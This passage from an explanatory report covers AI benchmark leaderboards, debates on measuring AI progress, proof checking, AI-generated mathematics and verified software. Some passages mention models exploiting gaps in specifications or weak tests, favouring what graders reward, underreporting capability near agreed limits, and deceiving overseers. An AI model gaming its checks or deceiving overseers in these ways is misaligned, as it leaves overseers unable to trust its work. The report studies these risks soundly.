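
- MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, which had been in the index only since August 2025
- LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests

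The instruction-following test IFBench was dropped in June because it no longer separated the leading models. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was dropped in September. A saturated test has little effect on the order of the leading models, so the weight it carries in the overall score is wasted. If all the leading models score between 95% and 97% on a test that counts for 10% of the overall score, the test can separate them by at most 0.2 points.

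Removing only a test's easy questions has a similar effect to replacing the test. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solve all 30 easy problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, so leaving those problems out widens the gap from about 6 points to 11.

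The replacements have mostly been tasks for agents. Evaluations in which models use tools make up 70% of version 5.0. But agent tests don't last long either. GDPval-AA, which tests professional work, had the largest weight in June, at 20%, and had been removed by the end of October. None of the nine current evaluations was in the January version in the same form.

Artificial Analysis has also been giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, to make the index harder to game. It reported in September that these tests' share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2. The share then rose to 60% in version 5.0. A developer that had tuned its models to the public questions would lose points when the weights shifted this way.

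Other updates correct mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis fixed errors in the answer key of its test of long documents. It also raised the time limit for grading programs in SciCode from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct code had been failing. It cut its knowledge test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing easy or published questions, while also adding new ones and rewriting ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis says new grader models in August raised scores slightly. In November it regraded every model on CritPt, which may be why Claude Opus 5.5's score has risen from 58 to 59 since version 5.0 came out.

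Sometimes the tasks and the harness change together. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had 89 tasks, which agents attempted in a harness called Terminus 2 with a limit of 250 turns. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis used 66 tasks, a harness called mini-swe-agent and a limit of 500 steps. The best score had been 91.4% on the old version and was 67% on the new one in October, although no model had become worse at using a command line.

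For the same reason, scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on September 1, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November on harder tests. Plotting both scores on one chart would make it look as if Anthropic's models had stopped improving. The gaps between models also change from version to version. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0.

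To handle changes between index versions, Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, stores the date of each snapshot and checks the index version before updating any score. Following progress over time requires running the old models on the new tests or using a scale that links the versions statistically. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for this purpose alongside version 5.0.

### Gemini 4 Argon on three leaderboards

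In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on one leaderboard and behind it on two others. The figures come from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Artificial Analysis.

| | Vals Index, October 6 | Epoch Capabilities Index, October 23 | Artificial Analysis, October 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 166 | 50 |
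| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 169 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 169 | 57 |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Argon seems to be especially good at some kinds of office work, which Vals AI weights more heavily than Artificial Analysis does. Vals AI concentrates on work with economic value, such as finance and software, and Argon came first on its test of financial analysis. Argon also had the best score on AutomationBench-AA, the test of business workflows, but that test counts for only 5% of Artificial Analysis' index.

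Epoch's 3-point gap between Argon and Astra is also small enough for individual benchmarks to rank them in the opposite order. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and a difficulty halfway between the two models, Epoch's formula predicts scores of 47% for Argon and 53% for Astra. Ordinary differences between benchmarks could easily reverse that order. With a slope of 0.21, the predicted scores are 42% and 58%.

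Test conditions also differ between leaderboards. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, so an evaluator that ran it at low effort would rank it far lower. Evaluators can also handle refusals differently. When Claude Fable 5 declined a request for safety reasons, they could either count a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis used the older model, which took over on roughly 8% of tasks. The resulting score measures the product as customers experience it, but it combines answers from both models.

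### The top places up to December 2026

First place on Artificial Analysis' index changed hands several times in the autumn. At the start of September, Google's best model was in tenth place, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The leaders on three dates were:

| Date | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | Claude Opus 5 (63) | Claude Fable 5 (62) |
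| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) | Gemini 4 Carbon (60) |

The September scores from Artificial Analysis use an older version of the index, so they can't be compared with the others. On October 28, one day after version 5.0 appeared, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although only selected users had access to it. Google had risen from tenth to first in less than two months. Fable 5.2 replaced Carbon at the top in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, the highest of 74 models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and it took third place with a small gain over Carbon. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family were still the strongest public models in early December.

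Even then, another benchmark had a different leader. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading, where its creators expect the most advanced models to be most valuable. They deliberately left out other fields, such as government and real estate. The article also calls GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, so a programmer who chose it for its overall rank might be disappointed.

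Being near the top of several leaderboards is good evidence that a model is strong. But the order of the top few models depends so much on the tasks, weights and settings that a buyer would learn more from the individual tests closest to their own work.

### Benchmarks that Epoch marks as flawed

A ranking also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks and label them "Verified" or "Flawed", or report that there is too little information for a verdict. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced eight reviews, with one benchmark labeled "Verified", three labeled "Flawed" and four left without a verdict. The lack of information about those four is itself a problem, because users can't judge them either.

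Broken tasks can be especially damaging to an estimate of underlying ability. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, so that even a perfect model scores 70%. Epoch's formula is built for scores that can approach 100%, so a 70% score on this benchmark alone would imply a capability only $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\alpha_b$ points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope $\alpha_b$ of 0.1, that is 8.5 points, however capable the model is. Other benchmarks would raise the estimate, but the flawed one would still lower it most for the strongest models. In a weighted average, the same benchmark would lower a perfect model's score by 30% of that benchmark's weight.

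### Measuring the pace of progress

People now use such measures to judge how fast AI is improving as well as which model is best. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Such an estimate requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress, which is a much stricter requirement than putting models in the right order.

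Raw benchmark scores can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose a model's capability on Epoch's scale rises by exactly 10 points a year, and a benchmark has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty 20 points above the model's starting capability. The model's yearly scores would be about 1%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 99%. On that benchmark alone, progress would seem to accelerate suddenly and then slow down.

Epoch's index corrects for this if its formula is right. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. In both, the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. The gap between two Elo ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other, but it doesn't measure how much more capable that model is either.

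Agreement between two measures is only partial evidence that they are right. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both showed progress becoming roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The forum post argues that the two could share an artefact, because people choose and build benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If developers were also concentrating on the skills that benchmarks test, both measures would show a larger acceleration than actually occurred in AI's general usefulness.

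OpenAI has suggested a measure that needs no tasks or graders. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

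$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity falls smoothly as models improve, so it doesn't require harder questions every few months.

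Pretraining loss can give a very different impression of the pace of progress. In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on its own code. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Nobody has established how much ability a given drop in loss adds, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's models were becoming capable seven times as fast.

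On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The ARC-AGI-3 results support his objection, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, and changing the harness doesn't affect how well the underlying model predicts text.

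Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. It depends on which text the testers choose, and a model trained on similar text will predict that text better. Companies usually want high scores on a leaderboard, but a company near an agreed limit would want its model to look less capable than it is.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and use the computing power to train the model to solve problems and act as an agent. The model could then become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

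## What verifiable reasoning is expected to enable

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is harder than checking an answer. A person who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. When checking is this much easier than finding, a model can guess thousands of times while a computer checks each guess and keeps those that pass. Many hopes for AI depend on this difference, including new mathematics, software without bugs, and human control of systems more capable than people.

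### Easy to check, quick to learn

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction. According to Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
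- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

These are roughly the conditions under which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works well. Preparation can help a task meet them, for example when someone writes an answer key or a thorough test suite. It helps less with other tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes only a moment.

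The fourth condition matters most on hard problems. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, only about 9% of the accepted attempts are correct. To raise that to 99%, the checker must wrongly accept only about one in 100,000 incorrect attempts. A test suite that is good enough for easy tasks may therefore be useless for a problem that models almost never solve.

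Much of what models have learned since 2025 fits Wei's prediction. They quickly mastered ARC Prize's games but still struggled with Epoch AI's research tasks and METR's judgement tasks. But benchmarks are a biased sample, because people mostly build them from tasks that are easy to check. Models also made some of their fastest progress on olympiad proofs and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which people had to grade because there was no automatic check.

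A task can also be easy to check but infeasible to solve. Anyone can check the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody has a practical way to find them from the product on an ordinary computer. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so an unsolved task is never evidence against it. There is better support for the more modest claim that, when two tasks are similarly difficult, developers can train a model faster on the one that is easy to check accurately.

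Checking results is slow in the natural sciences. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap for AI-run laboratories, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. AI systems have proposed drug candidates and antibody fragments that worked in the laboratory, but people chose the problems and ran the experiments. A published correction to a well-known materials project withdrew the project's main claims of novelty and removed a compound that had leaked from the training data. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment without human help.

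### How a proof assistant works

Mathematics has an unusually good checker. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and the one most used for AI-generated mathematics is Lean. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
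    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number $n$ as even if some whole number $k$ satisfies $n = 2k$. The next two lines state the theorem that if $a$ and $b$ are even, then $a + b$ is even. The rest is the proof, which takes a $k$ with $a = 2k$ and an $m$ with $b = 2m$, then uses $k + m$ to show that $a + b$ is even. A built-in arithmetic procedure called `omega` proves the remaining equation, $a + b = 2(k + m)$. If the proof used $k + m + 1$ instead, the equation would be false and Lean would reject the proof.

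Lean translates the whole proof into elementary logical steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks each one. Users therefore don't have to trust `omega`, or the person or model that wrote the proof. A bug in `omega` could make a proof fail, but it couldn't make the kernel accept an invalid step. Users do have to trust the kernel and a few basic axioms. They can reduce the risk of a kernel bug by checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

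The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author forgets the 2 and defines $n$ as even if $n = k$ for some whole number $k$. Every number is now "even" and the theorem becomes trivial, but Lean still accepts the same proof. The author can catch such a mistake by trying to prove that 3 is not even, which is impossible with the faulty definition.

People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but they can skip the proof. This saves a lot of work when the statement takes a page and the proof takes hundreds of thousands of lines. A tool called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement people have read and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

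### New mathematics

OpenAI and other companies expect AI to extend mathematics, and this expectation now has the strongest evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof that it can, along with a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that they needed 88 hours.

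The exact statement matters here too. OpenAI's proof is about a breakdown in a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the official description of the prize problem accepts. But a reader who hears that the equations "blow up" may think the proof covers a fluid with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that version in November, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalization.

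The other major example concerns the cost of multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes about $n^3$ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply $2 \times 2$ matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying the trick again to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix means that doubling $n$ multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8, which gives

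$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called $\omega$. By 2024, researchers had shown that it is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. The answer is 9/4, so at best, doubling $n$ multiplies the work by about $2^{9/4} \approx 4.76$.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's two-part answer for the exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$. In October, OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, and in November it released a 111-page paper showing that $\omega$ is no lower. Anyone can check a fast method, which shows that $\omega$ is small, by multiplying out its formulas, but showing that $\omega$ is no lower requires a proof about every possible method. The November proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain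 networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the networks become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

The Lean version covers slightly less than the paper. It states that $\omega$ equals 9/4 for methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent in most settings. The paper also gives a lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for each matrix size $n$, which is about 2.8 million for $n = 1{,}000$. The Lean version doesn't include this bound, so anyone who needs it has to rely on the written proof.

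In early December, an outside project rebuilt the formal proof from scratch. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two independent checkers accepted all of the proof's roughly 258,000 lines, and that the proof used only the standard axioms and left no gaps. The auditors also formalized the missing step in a side result about ordinary logic circuits, which OpenAI had argued for only in prose. The step shows that any circuit that tests a long list for repeated items must exceed a certain size. To test their definition, the auditors then proved that such circuits exist in their formal model. A faulty definition could have ruled out every circuit, and the size claim would then have been true only because there were no circuits for it to describe.

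Successes like these come from a much larger number of attempts. OpenAI's collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series in late November, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), and the model had received about 4,000 research problems. If each series represents one problem, roughly one problem in eleven produced work in the collection. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. That average can't be used to estimate the thinking time a new problem will need, because it excludes failed attempts.

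Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the first 722 manuscripts the day after they appeared because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Only about 42% of the main results had been formalized, and none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. The share withdrawn is small, but it counts only mistakes noticed within a day.

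### Software proved to meet its specification

A test suite checks a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number, and someone has hidden a flaw that only one value triggers. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it. A proof that the program always behaves correctly would rule out any such flaw.

Proofs like this have been possible for decades, but they have taken a lot of labor. In 2009, Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, with a proof that ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream by removing most of this labor. The argument is persuasive because the model can write ugly proofs and get most of them wrong,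 as long as the checker accepts one.

Benchmarks from 2025 already showed quick progress. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The Lean figure is surely out of date, since AI has now produced Lean proofs of famous open problems. However, most of these tasks were small programs, so the results are weak evidence of how much work it would take to verify a large, changing codebase.

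As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reviewers would notice that omission in a sorting program, but omissions are harder to notice in a payroll system, which has thousands of such requirements, many of them unwritten and known only to the people who run it. A model trained to satisfy a formal specification may learn to exploit its omissions, as agents already exploit weak tests.

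Models can help write specifications, but someone has to check them. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested specification writing separately in *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark. The best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only about half of the tasks. Newer models are probably much better, but a proof checker can't confirm that a specification is right, because the only thing to compare it with is what people want.

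A verified program also depends on things its proof doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, such as how the operating system handles files, and from mistakes in specifications and verification tools. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) spent about six years of processor time testing the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler, and found no errors that made it produce wrong code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Verification works very well on the part it covers, so the remaining bugs tend to come from what the proof assumes or leaves out.

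### Overseeing systems more capable than people

If people can check work they couldn't have done, they might be able to supervise an AI system that is much more capable than they are. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds a strong version of this view and thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy.

An overseer's one real advantage is the right to reject work that is too hard to check. For example, no method can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but someone who has asked for a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a simpler one. This rule is harder to apply to a business strategy or a new drug, where rejecting everything uncertain would mean rejecting almost everything useful. Checking also gets harder if the system is trying to deceive, because the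 deception succeeds if the overseer misses even one flaw.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the overseer's judgement with proof where possible. Under the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

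For example, an AI system might control the chlorine in a town's water. The world model would describe the pumps, valves and chemistry, and the specification would set a maximum concentration. Before the system adjusted a valve, it would have to supply a proof that the concentration would stay below the maximum. Even if the system were far better than any engineer at running the plant, the engineers would only need to understand the model and the maximum. But if a valve sticks in a way the model doesn't include, the proof no longer applies to the real plant.

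Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve human bodies and societies, for which nobody has accurate enough models. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the world's current state that nobody can make. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but argue that AI could help build better models and that the models can include explicit estimates of their uncertainty.

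The critics are right about open-ended uses. It is hard to imagine a useful specification for an assistant that talks to millions of people, let alone a proof that it never harms one of them. The proposal is more promising for systems that engineers can already model well, such as a chip, a power grid or the water plant. The mathematical results of 2026 remove the doubt about whether AI can produce very long proofs at an acceptable cost. They don't help with the world model or the specification, because mathematical definitions don't have to match a physical system.

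### Whether the skill spreads to work without a check

Models trained on checkable tasks are also expected to improve at tasks nobody can check. This expectation has the highest economic stakes but less direct evidence. Wei expected a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. If the skill transfers widely enough, the gap between verifiable and other tasks will be smaller.

Some training on checkable problems is meant to improve a model's performance on other problems. The essay *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that can be checked directly, such as code with its own tests, from problems that only resemble others with known answers. Training on competition problems with an answer key works only if the model can then solve problems without one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei discusses, doesn't need to carry what it learns over to new problems. It proposes solutions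 to a single problem, scores them and improves the best, for instance to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Overfitting does no harm when only that problem needs solving, though it would make a benchmark score misleading.

It is less certain that gains in mathematics spread to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Its gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other areas, while training on written solutions often made it lose general abilities. The training method may therefore matter as much as the subject. But many of the tests in other areas had definite answers, so the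 study is better evidence about transfer to new subjects than about transfer to work that can't be checked.

In a more direct comparison from OpenAI's first o1 results in 2024, people preferred an early version of o1 to the older GPT-4o by a wide margin on mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks. That was one early model, and developers have since added many other kinds of training, which makes later progress hard to interpret. When a model gets better at freelance design projects, the cause may be skill learned from mathematics, direct practice on design, or a better base model. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model on different mixtures of tasks and have experts compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

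One way to avoid relying on transfer is to make more tasks checkable. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using an LLM judge to score each answer against a rubric, or list of requirements. On a medical benchmark, this worked up to about 30% better than asking the judge for a single overall score. The benchmark also used rubrics, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that satisfy rubrics. Epoch AI's trials on its own work showed that such answers can still be unusable.

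In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that ordinary documents, such as blog posts and reports, will come with a checklist on which several models confirm that the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. If three models each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. If they have the same blind spots, all three may miss nearly 100 in 1,000. LLM judges often share biases, so the true figure is probably well above one in 1,000. The checklist could still catch many careless mistakes, but three ticks would be much weaker evidence of correctness than they appear.

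Training against imperfect checks may also spread a habit of trying to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made versions of o3 give more weight to what a grader would reward. A proof checker leaves little room for this because it accepts only valid proofs of the given statement. A rubric leaves much more room, so extending the training to essays and research plans could teach models to be persuasive faster than it teaches them to be right.

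### Results that nobody understands

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without anyone knowing why. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that this falls short of solving the problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding much of it. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite danger, that an inspiring argument with gaps can hold a field back for years.

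Days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had similarly warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The solution itself would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers already simulate fluids well.

What has happened since is mixed. Researchers digested the October half of the matrix result quickly. Within weeks, several had found their own proofs or extended it, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had written an explanation. In November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results by how well people had digested them:

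| Result | Form of the proof in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations (fluids without friction), with no outside force | Readable paper and Lean version |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | Lean version and a paper whose strategy is clear but which needs rewriting |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Enormous Lean proof only |

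Alpöge generated the last of these with an internal AI model, and mathematicians began working backwards from the code to learn how the proof works. This is probably the clearest case so far of people knowing that a major theorem is true before knowing why.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee worries about too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. Each author may now appear on at most five papers, and all papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantial use.

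Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the result, its importance and the main ideas of the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even if it correctly proves an important theorem.

The video is a weaker test than a conversation, since an author can rehearse a script and nobody can ask questions. Reviewers also don't have to watch it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The committee describes the rules as experiments and plans to keep the ones that work.
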